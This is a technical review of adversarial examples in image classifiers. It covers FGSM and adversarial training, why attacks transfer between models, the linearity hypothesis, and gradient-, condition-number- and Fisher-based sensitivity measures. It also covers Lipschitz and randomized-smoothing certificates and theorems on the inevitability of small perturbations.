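The linear explanation also implies that a network can be confident about inputs that belong to no class. Doubling an image doubles its linear score, so a linear model should grow more confident as inputs get further from its training data. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had recently used evolutionary search to produce abstract patterns that networks confidently labelled as familiar objects. Goodfellow and colleagues call such images "rubbish class" examples and argue that they can be found without an elaborate search.

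Goodfellow et al. drew 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 784 pixels. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. The maxout network's errors were spread very unevenly across the digits, with 45.3% classified as 5s and none as 8s. Moving the noise slightly along the gradient for a particular class was usually enough to produce that class. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded in one attempt for every sample when the target was "frog" or "truck" and for 24.7% of samples when it was "airplane", the hardest target.

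About two thirds of the values in such noise lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so no camera could have produced it. The results also only partly fit the linear account. The RBF network behaved as predicted, but the truly linear model made far fewer errors than the maxout network, so something besides linearity must affect how often noise fools a model. A further experiment shows a difference between rubbish inputs and ordinary adversarial examples. Training a maxout network on the noise eliminated its errors on noise but did not significantly lower its error rate on real digits, and noise altered by a single FGSM step still fooled the network.

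### Training on the attack

Since FGSM costs so little, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples at every step of training. They replaced the ordinary loss with

αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y),

using α = 0.5, so that clean and attacked images counted equally. The attacked images always come from the network's current parameters. As soon as the network learns to handle one set of perturbations, it faces another.

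For logistic regression, the worst case can be written down exactly. The attacker lowers y times the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so training on attacked images alone means minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The formula in the paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only when y = 1. The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the penalty is inside the logarithm and its effect can become negligible. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 5. An image on which y times the score is 5 has a loss of 0.69 under attack, which still has a strong effect on the weights during training. If y times the score reaches 15, the loss is about 0.00005 and that effect nearly disappears. Ordinary weight decay would still apply its full penalty. Later work on linear regression has made the connection more precise.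 *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) presents the ℓ1 norm as the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, which is why the sum of absolute weights appears. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) relates ℓ∞ adversarial training to the lasso, the standard form of regression with an ℓ1 penalty.

Weight decay worked much less well than adversarial training for a maxout network. With an ℓ1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundredth of the ε that worked well in adversarial training, the network got stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed it to learn but didn't improve its results on new digits.

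Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error rate on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The test set has 10,000 digits, so this is ten fewer errors, which could easily be luck. The network was also still making errors on attacked training digits, so Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its errors on attacked validation digits to decide when to stop training. In five runs the larger network averaged 0.782%, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training. That is better evidence of a benefit, although the stopping rule had changed too. They describe 0.782% as the best published result for a version of MNIST in which the model has no information about which pixels are neighbours, but statistically no different from the 0.79% of an earlier method.

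Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Cosma Shalizi had wondered whether such training would just move the adversarial examples somewhere else. This result partly answers his question, because the attack used the trained network's own gradients. When the network did misclassify an example, its confidence was still high, at 81.4% on average.

To check that the direction of the perturbations mattered, they also trained networks on digits with random noise. For one network, they randomly added ε to or subtracted it from each pixel, making the changes exactly as large as those of FGSM. For another, they drew the noise uniformly between −ε and ε. The networks' error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4% respectively, both close to the 89.4% of a network with no such training. The arithmetic of the linear score predicts this result, because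 random changes mostly cancel out and leave the network with nothing difficult to learn.

Perturbations made on the original network caused the adversarially trained network to misclassify 19.6% of digits, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by perturbations made on the trained network itself. This is puzzling, because an attacker using that network's own gradients should do at least as well as one using another network's. The difference is small, but it may mean that a single step was no longer finding the worst perturbation. In 2018, Goodfellow wrote that attacks using more computation could break the adversarially trained network, and that the strongest later defences had tended to reduce accuracy on clean images.

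Training with this method also can't take into account how the perturbation will change when the parameters change. It can respond only to the current perturbation, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother attacks that avoid this problem, but found them less useful for improving accuracy, perhaps because they were easier to resist. They also disagreed with the 2013 finding that it is best to perturb the hidden layers. In their experiments, networks with unbounded hidden units made their internal values so large that a fixed perturbation no longer mattered.

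Adversarial training is only worthwhile for a model that can learn to resist adversarial examples. A linear model can't be constant around each training image and still give different answers to different images, because its score has the same slope everywhere. A network with a hidden layer can approximate a function that does both, if it has enough units. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore thought it misguided to criticize deep networks in particular, since deep networks at least have the capacity to resist adversarial examples.

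### Why an attack on one network fools another

The 2013 paper had shown that some adversarial examples transfer, but did not explain why networks with different designs or training data should make the same mistakes. Under the linear account, they do so because they learn similar weights. Machine learning works only because models trained on different samples of digits learn roughly the same thing. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow shows that two logistic regression models trained on separate sets of 3s and 7s have visibly similar weights. A perturbation that lines up with one set of weights will therefore line up with the other.

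Goodfellow and colleagues write that a perturbation doesn't have to align perfectly with the gradient. It only needs to have a positive dot product with the gradient and to be large enough. The second condition is harder to meet, since half of all random directions have a positive dot product with the gradient. Against a flat boundary, a perturbation at an angle of 60 degrees to the best direction has to be twice as long in the ℓ2 norm as one in the best direction, while one in a typical random direction in 784 dimensions has to be around 28 times as long. *Robustness of classifiers* covers the cases in between. For example, an attacker who can only search a random quarter of the dimensions needs a perturbation about twice the minimum length. An attacker with a rough idea of the target's weights can therefore use a much smaller perturbation than one who picks a direction at random. The extra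 length needed when alignment is imperfect also fits the 2013 experiments, in which few adversarial examples transferred at the minimum size and many more did once the perturbations were enlarged.

The paper supports the idea of broad regions with a plot of a maxout network's ten scores for one image of a 4 as the image moves along the FGSM direction. The scores follow long, nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer stays the same over a wide range of ε. At least for this image, then, the errors along this line are not confined to isolated pockets.

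Similar weights should also lead different models to make the *same* wrong guess. Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial examples on a maxout network, kept those that fooled it, and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network only 16.0% of the time. Most of that difference arises because the RBF network was fooled less often. When they counted only the images that both models got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. (Dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives the implied error rates, about 65% for softmax and 29% for RBF.)

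The linear classifier's higher agreement is what the theory predicts. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret, because it is well above chance for nine possible wrong answers and this was supposed to be the non-linear model. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier on 53.6% of shared errors, and Goodfellow and colleagues infer that it has a strong linear component of its own. But some digits may simply resemble each other, so that any reasonable classifier that mistakes a 4 will tend to call it a 9. Comparing the models' shared errors on unattacked digits would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't do this. It concludes only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the common mistakes, but not all of them.

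### Whether linearity is the cause

The experiments show convincingly that one gradient step is often enough to fool a network. Goodfellow and colleagues count this success as evidence for their explanation because they derived such a simple method from a linear approximation. But a step along the gradient can also succeed on a function that isn't linear. In the earlier example of x₁ + 3x₁x₂, the interaction between the inputs even helped the attacker. FGSM only requires the loss to end up high enough. Any smooth function is also nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the tiny step that changed GoogLeNet's label from panda to gibbon is weak evidence that the network is *unusually* linear.

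A more direct test would compare the rise in loss predicted by the gradient with the actual rise, over many images. The paper only has a plot for a single digit. Its segments must be straight because a maxout network is piecewise linear, so the important quantity is the number of pieces between the original image and the adversarial one. Goodfellow's post on KDnuggets has a similar plot for a picture of a car, which shows linear behaviour far from the data. This is more relevant to rubbish inputs than to small perturbations.

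Linearity also can't explain why some linear models are much easier to fool than others. The linear classifiers of 2013 needed distortions from 0.062 to 0.14, depending on their weight decay. Karpathy found the same pattern in linear classifiers trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. When regularisation was weak, imperceptible changes produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. Stronger regularisation made the weights smoother, and the changes then had to be noticeable. (Even his best model was right only 3.0% of the time among a thousand classes, and the smoothest was right 1.6% of the time.) All of these models are exactly linear, so the difference must come from the size and arrangement of their weights.

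Tanay and Griffin object to the derivation itself, because the score that the attacker has to overcome grows with the number of pixels just as the shift εmn does, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. If every pixel of a digit is replaced by four copies with the same weights, the perturbation's effect and the clean score both become four times as large, so the attacker gains no advantage. Tanay and Griffin found the same when they enlarged real digits from 28 to 200 pixels on each side. They also describe two classes of images that a linear classifier separates without any adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to use only the right half, so the attacker has to turn all of it grey to reach the boundary, and a person would notice that.

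This objection seems right about the attack, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random noise. As the image grows, the effect of noise grows only with √n, so it shrinks relative to the clean score. High dimension therefore doesn't necessarily make a classifier more vulnerable, but it does make the vulnerability much harder to notice in tests with random noise. The objection also doesn't refute Goodfellow and colleagues' more careful statement that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, though their claim that linearity is the primary cause needs further support.

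Later tests gave mixed results. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) reports nearly linear behaviour around recognised objects. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) ties linearity to overconfidence more clearly than to lost accuracy, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along FGSM directions than along random ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still repeats the original inference, presenting FGSM's effectiveness as a demonstration that the vulnerability comes from linearity in high dimensions, while *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes the existence of adversarial examples as an open problem.

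## Measuring sensitivity with derivatives and bounds

The linear approximation behind FGSM predicts how much damage a perturbation will do as well as which direction it should take. For an image x with input gradient g,

max J(x + δ) − J(x) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ≈ ε‖g‖\*,

where J is the loss and ‖g‖\* is the dual norm of the gradient. The right-hand side takes one gradient to compute and no search, which makes it the cheapest measure of worst-case sensitivity. It is also only an estimate. Other methods in this section give guarantees, but often ones too weak to use.

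### The dual norm of the gradient

The dual norm is the largest value of g·δ that a perturbation of size 1 can reach:

‖g‖\* = max {g·δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1}.

It depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. Take a gradient with two components, (3, −4), and a budget of 0.1:

| Budget limits | Best perturbation | Dual norm | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | (0.1, −0.1) | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
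| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | (0.06, −0.08) | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) | (0, −0.1) | ℓ∞: 4 | 0.4 |

The first row is FGSM. The last row is the case Lowd and Meek solved for spam filters, where the smallest change that evades the filter alters a single feature.

Which of two models is more sensitive can depend on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Suppose one model's gradient for a digit has 784 entries of 0.01 and another's has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The first gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 7.84 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.28, while the second has 1 for both. The first model is therefore more sensitive under an ℓ∞ budget and the second under an ℓ2 budget.

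The prediction fails when the gradient changes a lot within the budget. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of ℓ2 distance, the error is at most ½Mε². With a gradient norm of 5 and M = 10, a budget of 0.1 gives a predicted rise of 0.5 and an error of at most 0.05. At a budget of 1, the predicted rise is 5 and the error can also reach 5.

A very confident model produces a more misleading failure. The logistic loss for a score margin s is log(1 + exp(−s)), which at s = 10 has a value and a slope of only about 0.00005. If an attacker can lower the margin by 12, the gradient predicts a rise in loss of 0.0005, but the actual rise is 2.1 and the label flips. The gradient of the margin avoids this problem, since it doesn't shrink as confidence grows. (Some defences also make gradients small or useless without making the model less sensitive, which is known as gradient masking.)

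Experiments are needed to find how small the budget must be for first-order estimates to be reliable. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used such estimates to predict how much accuracy 60 published CIFAR-10 networks would keep under ℓ∞ attack. The estimates were meant as lower bounds and worked well for small budgets, but at 8/255, a standard budget for these images, some were higher than the accuracy measured under an actual attack. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) assume that first-order effects dominate up to that budget. This seems optimistic, especially since the 60 networks came from a benchmark of robust models, which tend to have smoother losses than ordinary ones.

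### Condition numbers

A gradient norm depends on units, so changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides it by 255. Numerical analysts avoid this by comparing relative changes. The condition number of a function at x is the largest ratio of the relative change in the output to the relative change in the input, for very small changes. If it is 5, changing the input by 1% of its norm changes the output by at most about 5% of the output's norm.

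Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, tested whether this number predicts how easily an attacker can fool a network on a particular image. Their network had one hidden layer of 100 units and classified 97% of MNIST test digits correctly. For its ten raw scores F(x), the condition number is

μ₂(x) = ‖A‖₂ ‖x‖₂ / ‖F(x)‖₂,

where A is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel, and ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

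Beerens and Higham also used a componentwise version, in which each pixel may change only by a percentage of its own value. Black pixels can't change, so an attack alters the ink of a digit and leaves the background clean, much as a blotchy pen would. They had documents such as cheques and postcodes in mind, where a smudged background might look suspicious.

For 1,000 correctly classified test images, they compared the condition numbers with the sizes of the smallest perturbations their attacks found. A useful condition number should be high where the perturbation is small, giving a negative correlation. The ordinary version had a correlation of −0.52 with the relative ℓ2 size of the attack. The componentwise version had correlations of −0.33 with an attack that minimised the largest percentage change and −0.34 with one that minimised the ℓ2 length of the change in the ink. Squaring these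 correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 27% of the variation in the first case and 11–12% in the others.

Beerens and Higham suggest that the componentwise correlations are weaker because those attacks needed larger perturbations, for which a linear approximation is less accurate. The last figure also compares a condition number based on one norm with attack sizes measured in another. Even the ordinary condition number measures only how fast the scores can change, not how far they must change to alter the label. A digit whose top two scores are almost tied is easy to attack even if the scores change slowly with the input. The condition number also counts changes that raise all ten scores equally, which never alter the label. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of its gradient, the estimate that Balda and colleagues' approach yields, avoids both problems.

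A tester can estimate these derivatives without access to the network's internals. Beerens and Higham also estimated the Jacobian by raising each pixel by 0.001 in turn and recording the scores, which is the one-factor-at-a-time method of older sensitivity analysis. Attacks using these estimates worked essentially as well as those using exact derivatives. Each estimate of the Jacobian takes one query per pixel, so large images require many queries.

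### Measuring perturbations by their effect on the probabilities

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the dependence on units in a different way. They measure the size of a perturbation by how much it changes the model's probabilities, using ideas from information geometry, which treats sets of probability distributions as curved surfaces with distances between them. The central object is the Fisher information matrix

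F(x) = Σ p_c g_c g_cᵀ,

where p_c is the model's probability for class c, g_c is the gradient of log p_c with respect to the input, and the sum runs over all classes. For a small perturbation δ, the quantity ½δᵀF(x)δ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Shu and Zhu define the influence of a perturbation as the largest possible value of

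(∇J·δ)² / (δᵀF(x)δ).

Rescaling the pixels multiplies the ratio's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. The formula works equally well for perturbations of the network's weights, where it lets an analyst compare layers whose weights have very different sizes.

Shu and Zhu applied the influence measure to the image networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 generally had lower influence values. Its 95th percentile on test images was 0.352, compared with 0.678 for ResNet50, and Shu and Zhu recommend it as both less sensitive and more accurate. They also added 3,000 artificial outliers, each made by overlapping two different digits, to the MNIST images. The influence measure detected these outliers with better precision than the gradient norm did.

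The invariance has a cost that Shu and Zhu don't discuss. With two classes, let s be the difference between the raw scores. Then the gradient of log p₁ is p₂∇s, and F(x) = p₁p₂∇s∇sᵀ. If class 1 is the one in the loss, the influence is

p₂²(∇s·δ)² / (p₁p₂(∇s·δ)²) = p₂/p₁.

Because the gradient has cancelled out, an image classified with 60% confidence gets an influence of 0.67 whether the network around it is steep or almost flat. The same calculation for more classes gives (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of the class in the loss, as long as changing the pixels can move each class's score independently of the others. By this formula, the percentiles of 0.678 and 0.352 correspond to confidences of about 60% and 74%. So for whole images, the comparison probably shows that DenseNet121 is more confident, and reveals little about how it responds to pixel changes. The formula would also explain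 why the measure finds outliers, since a network should be unsure about two overlapping digits. The cancellation is incomplete when the perturbation covers fewer pixel values than there are classes, so influence maps for single pixels can still be informative. Shu and Zhu used such maps to choose one pixel in each of two images, and altering that pixel changed ResNet50's prediction.

*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) keeps the Fisher matrix but measures the perturbation by its ordinary ℓ2 length, so the result depends on how steeply the network's output changes with its input. For perturbations of length at most ε, the largest change in the probabilities is about ½λ₁ε², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F(x). The corresponding eigenvector is the most sensitive direction.

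The full matrix is too large to build for most images. One of Sengupta and Anastasio's tasks uses retinal scans of 256 by 256 pixels, so the matrix would have more than four billion entries. But the task has only three classes, so at most two eigenvalues can be nonzero, and they recover these from a three-by-three matrix, using one gradient per class. They then split each scan into a part along the sensitive directions and a remainder, and report that perturbing the sensitive part affected the classifier's confidence and accuracy more than perturbing the remainder.

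They warn that the sensitive part isn't a map of the relevant anatomy, and that the analysis holds only for very small perturbations. High confidence is a problem here too, because it shrinks λ₁. With two classes, λ₁ is p₁p₂‖∇s‖², where s is the score difference, so for the same ∇s it is about 250 times smaller at 99.9% confidence than at 50%. Confidence affects the direction less, because with two classes the direction is that of ∇s, which an ordinary ℓ2 attack would also use.

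### Multiplying through the layers

All of these measures describe what happens very near one input. A Lipschitz constant L bounds the change in output for every input x and every perturbation δ, whatever its size: ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. Nobody can compute the exact constant for a large network, but Szegedy and colleagues derived an upper bound in the 2013 paper by multiplying together bounds for the individual layers. If the first layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 3 and the second by at most 4, the two together can stretch it by at most 12. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the factor is the matrix's largest singular value. For rectified linear units and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch), the factor is at most 1.

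For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues give bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. The product of these bounds, leaving out the normalisation layers, is about 790,000.

To turn this into a certificate, suppose that the top score leads the next by 10. A perturbation of length r changes the gap between two scores by at most √2 × 790,000 × r. The label therefore can't change unless r is at least

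10 / (√2 × 790,000) ≈ 0.00001.

For an image with a margin of 10, the bound puts the nearest error at least 0.00001 away. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness step has a length of 0.004, about 400 times more. The attack in the same paper changed AlexNet's label with an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, or an ℓ2 length of about 2.5. Together, the bound and the attack place the true distance to the nearest error between 0.00001 and roughly 2.5.

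A small product would prove that a network is safe, but a large one doesn't prove that it is unsafe, because the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a factor of 10, so the bound is 100. Together they return the original numbers, so the true constant is 1. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that large bounds don't imply adversarial examples, and suggested penalising the bound during training.

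Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints*, apply the same idea to relative changes. They bound a network's condition number by a product over its layers, in which each weight matrix contributes the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. They were studying low-rank training, which saves computation by replacing each weight matrix with a product of thin ones. In a small MNIST network with 80% of its parameters removed, the layers' condition numbers grew drastically during training, but in the uncompressed network they grew only moderately. They attribute the compressed networks' lower adversarial robustness to this growth. To prevent it, they keep all the singular values of a layer within a narrow band. For example, a band from 0.9 to 1.1 limits the ratio to 1.22. They report that this preserves or improves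 accuracy on both clean and adversarial inputs.

Their bound needs a restriction on the inputs, because a low-rank layer sends some directions to zero. Consider a layer that receives two numbers and passes on only the first. Its single non-zero singular value is 1, so its ratio is also 1. At the input (0.001, 1), the output is 0.001, and adding 0.001 to the first number doubles it. An input change of about 0.1% changes the output by 100%, so the condition number there is about 1,000. The experiments may well support the method, but this product does not bound the condition number at every input.

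Derivative formulas can also show how a design choice affects sensitivity. Takahashi and colleagues studied differential attention, a variant of the mechanism that transformer networks use to weight different parts of an input. It computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and uses A₁ − λA₂ to cancel noise. If the gradients of A₁ and A₂ have equal length and λ is 0.8, the usual starting value, the combined gradient is 0.2 times as long as either one when they point the same way, 1.28 times as long when they are at right angles, and 1.8 times as long when they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages the gradients to oppose each other. In their experiments, image models with differential attention had opposed gradients more often than standard models did, and higher estimates of local Lipschitz constants. Attacks on them generally succeeded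 at least as often as attacks on standard models.

They also observed that stacking more of these layers improved resistance to small perturbations. To explain this, they compare two product bounds, aᴰ for differential attention and bᴰ for standard attention, where D is the number of layers, and conclude that the first must fall below the second beyond some depth. But if a and b are positive and a is larger than b, then aᴰ is larger than bᴰ at every depth, so the bounds can't cross. Even if they could, the network with the smaller upper bound might be the more sensitive one. Depth may still improve resistance, but this comparison doesn't explain why.

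### When the whole dataset can shift

Robust accuracy uses the same limit on an attacker's changes for every image. If the limit applied to the total change across all images instead, an attacker would do better to make small changes to images that are easily misclassified and larger changes to the rest. A similar problem arises without an attacker when the data in use differ somewhat from the test data. Distributionally robust optimisation covers both cases by finding the worst expected loss over all data distributions within some distance of the original.

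The Wasserstein distance is a natural choice because it measures how far the images have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the N images of a dataset move by d₁, …, d_N, the size of this shift is

((d₁ᵖ + … + d_Nᵖ)/N)^(1/p).

With p = 2, δ limits the root-mean-square movement, so some images can move much further than others. As p goes to infinity, δ limits the largest movement, and the problem becomes the familiar one in which each image can move by at most δ.

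Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, worked out how quickly the worst expected loss V(δ) grows as the distribution begins to shift. Unlike the two position papers on sensitivity analysis, they treat adversarial examples explicitly, as one application of a theorem that also covers regression and the pricing of financial options. For small δ,

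V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δΥ, with Υ = (average of ‖g‖\*^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The sensitivity of the whole dataset is a kind of average of the dual norms of the individual gradients. For two images whose gradients have dual norms of 1 and 7, separate budgets give q = 1, and Υ is the plain average, 4. A shared root-mean-square budget gives q = 2 and Υ = √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. The attacker gains the extra 25% by moving the first image by 0.2δ and the second by 1.4δ.

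Bai and colleagues turned the theorem into an attack in their 2023 paper. Each image moves in its own steepest direction by

δ (‖g‖\*/Υ)^(q−1).

When q is 1, the exponent is zero and every image moves by exactly δ. If the norm on images is also ℓ∞, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, and the attack is FGSM. Repeating it in small steps and projecting back into the budget after each one gives projected gradient descent (PGD).

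Sharing the budget across images lowers accuracy considerably. The leading networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, kept an average accuracy of 57.7% on CIFAR-10 when each image had its own ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. When the images shared a root-mean-square budget of the same size, the average fell to 45.5%. With ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, it fell from 75.8% to 61.7%. Bai and colleagues got these results only after replacing a loss that wasted budget on images the network already got wrong. With the old loss, accuracy under the shared ℓ∞ attack was 79.0%, far higher than under the attack with separate budgets. Sharing the budget can never make the best attack weaker, so the high figure came from a poor search.

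The same theory gives their quick estimate of robust accuracy. If misclassified images have an average loss W, the share of clean accuracy that survives is at least roughly

(W − V(0) − δΥ) / (W − V(0)).

For W = 2.5, an overall average loss of 0.5 and δΥ = 0.6, this comes to 70%. Computing this estimate and a matching upper estimate for 100 images took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, while AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, took about 3 to 40 minutes. These bounds, which Bai and colleagues call "certified", hold only in the limit as δ goes to zero, so an estimate at 8/255 is a forecast rather than a proven bound.

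Bartl and colleagues also prove that letting the model's parameters adapt to the shift doesn't reduce the worst-case loss to first order, meaning that any reduction shrinks faster than δ as δ approaches zero. The exception is when several parameter settings fit the original data equally well, because choosing the one with the smallest Υ then gives a lower worst-case loss to first order. Large networks may have many such settings, and practical values of δ aren't infinitesimal, so adversarial training can still help a good deal.

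In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) tried such training on five networks from RobustBench. They trained each one for up to 20 more passes through CIFAR-10, using attacks with a shared budget. Accuracy under these attacks rose for all five, by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points. Accuracy under attacks with separate budgets rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, which had learned from large additional datasets. The abstract's claim that the method maintains this kind of robustness is therefore true of only two of the five networks. All five lost clean accuracy, by 1 to 3.6 points. The tests used 20 steps of much the same attack as the training, and a stronger attack could reduce the gains.

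### Randomised smoothing

A certificate has to hold at the full budget, and for large networks the product of layer bounds is usually too large to provide one. Bai and colleagues mention several alternatives, including exact solvers and relaxations that replace the network with an easier optimisation problem. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter instead built a new classifier around the network and bounded that classifier's sensitivity without analysing the network.

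The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that the network gives this answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. With p = 0.9 it drops to 0.64, and with p = 0.6 to 0.13. (A slightly larger radius is possible if the tester also has an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up.)

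The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance R from the image, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−R/σ), so if 1% of noisy copies cross, the boundary is 2.33σ away. An attacker who moves the image that far toward the boundary ties the vote, because half of the copies then fall on each side. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary is worse for the defender. In Lipschitz terms, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, however irregular the network is.

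This is consistent with the finding that random noise is a poor way to look for adversarial examples. The certificate does not rule out errors in the original network very close to the image. Such errors take up so small a share of the surrounding space that they hardly affect the vote.

The guarantee depends on an estimate of p, so it has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose a tester runs the network 100,000 times on noisy copies of one image, gets the same answer every time, and accepts a 0.1% risk of error. The tester can then conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit, but it also hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes and p falls.

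Cohen and colleagues certified an accuracy of at least 49% on ImageNet against every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 0.5, apart from the sampling risk. That length is small for images of this size. Even a perturbation of length 1.16, spread evenly over some 150,000 pixel values, changes each by only 0.003, less than one brightness step.

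## Proofs about when small perturbations must exist

Theorists have also proved the opposite of a certificate, namely that a small damaging perturbation must exist under certain assumptions, whether or not an attack finds it. Some theorems make assumptions about how the data are distributed, and others about the network's weights or training. Whether a theorem applies to real image classifiers depends mostly on its assumptions.

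### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a dataset simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere it is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving points along the surface of their own sphere, so that the right answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

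Concentration of measure explains how rare errors can still be close to most points. In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near any region that takes up a non-negligible share of it. On the inner sphere, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a single coordinate is usually small, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a classifier makes errors only where the first coordinate is above 0.104, which is a cap around one pole covering 1% of the surface. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it needs to move only about 0.1 to reach an error.

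A cap turns out to be the best case for the defender. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a circle encloses the most area for its perimeter. Among all error regions of the same size, a cap is on average the farthest from a random point on the sphere. For any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

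Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

in n dimensions. With n = 500, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were close to this limit.

The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this dataset. One of the three designs has an ellipsoid as its boundary and is perfect if each of 500 coefficients lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it met that condition. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but well over half of its coefficients were out of range (the paper gives both 325 and 394). The effects of these coefficients average out at a random point, but an attacker can find errors by choosing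 a direction in which they don't. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that even a modest sample is enough for a nearly perfect robust classifier if it uses the distances between points. Two random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one.

### Limits for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that does not depend on the classifier's error rate. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of a high-dimensional sphere, other labels cover at least half, and nearly every point on the sphere is close to a region that large. For example, if the class is spread evenly over half of a 500-dimensional sphere, at least 90% of its points are either misclassified or within 0.1 of a different label. Over 99.99% are misclassified or within 0.2 of one.

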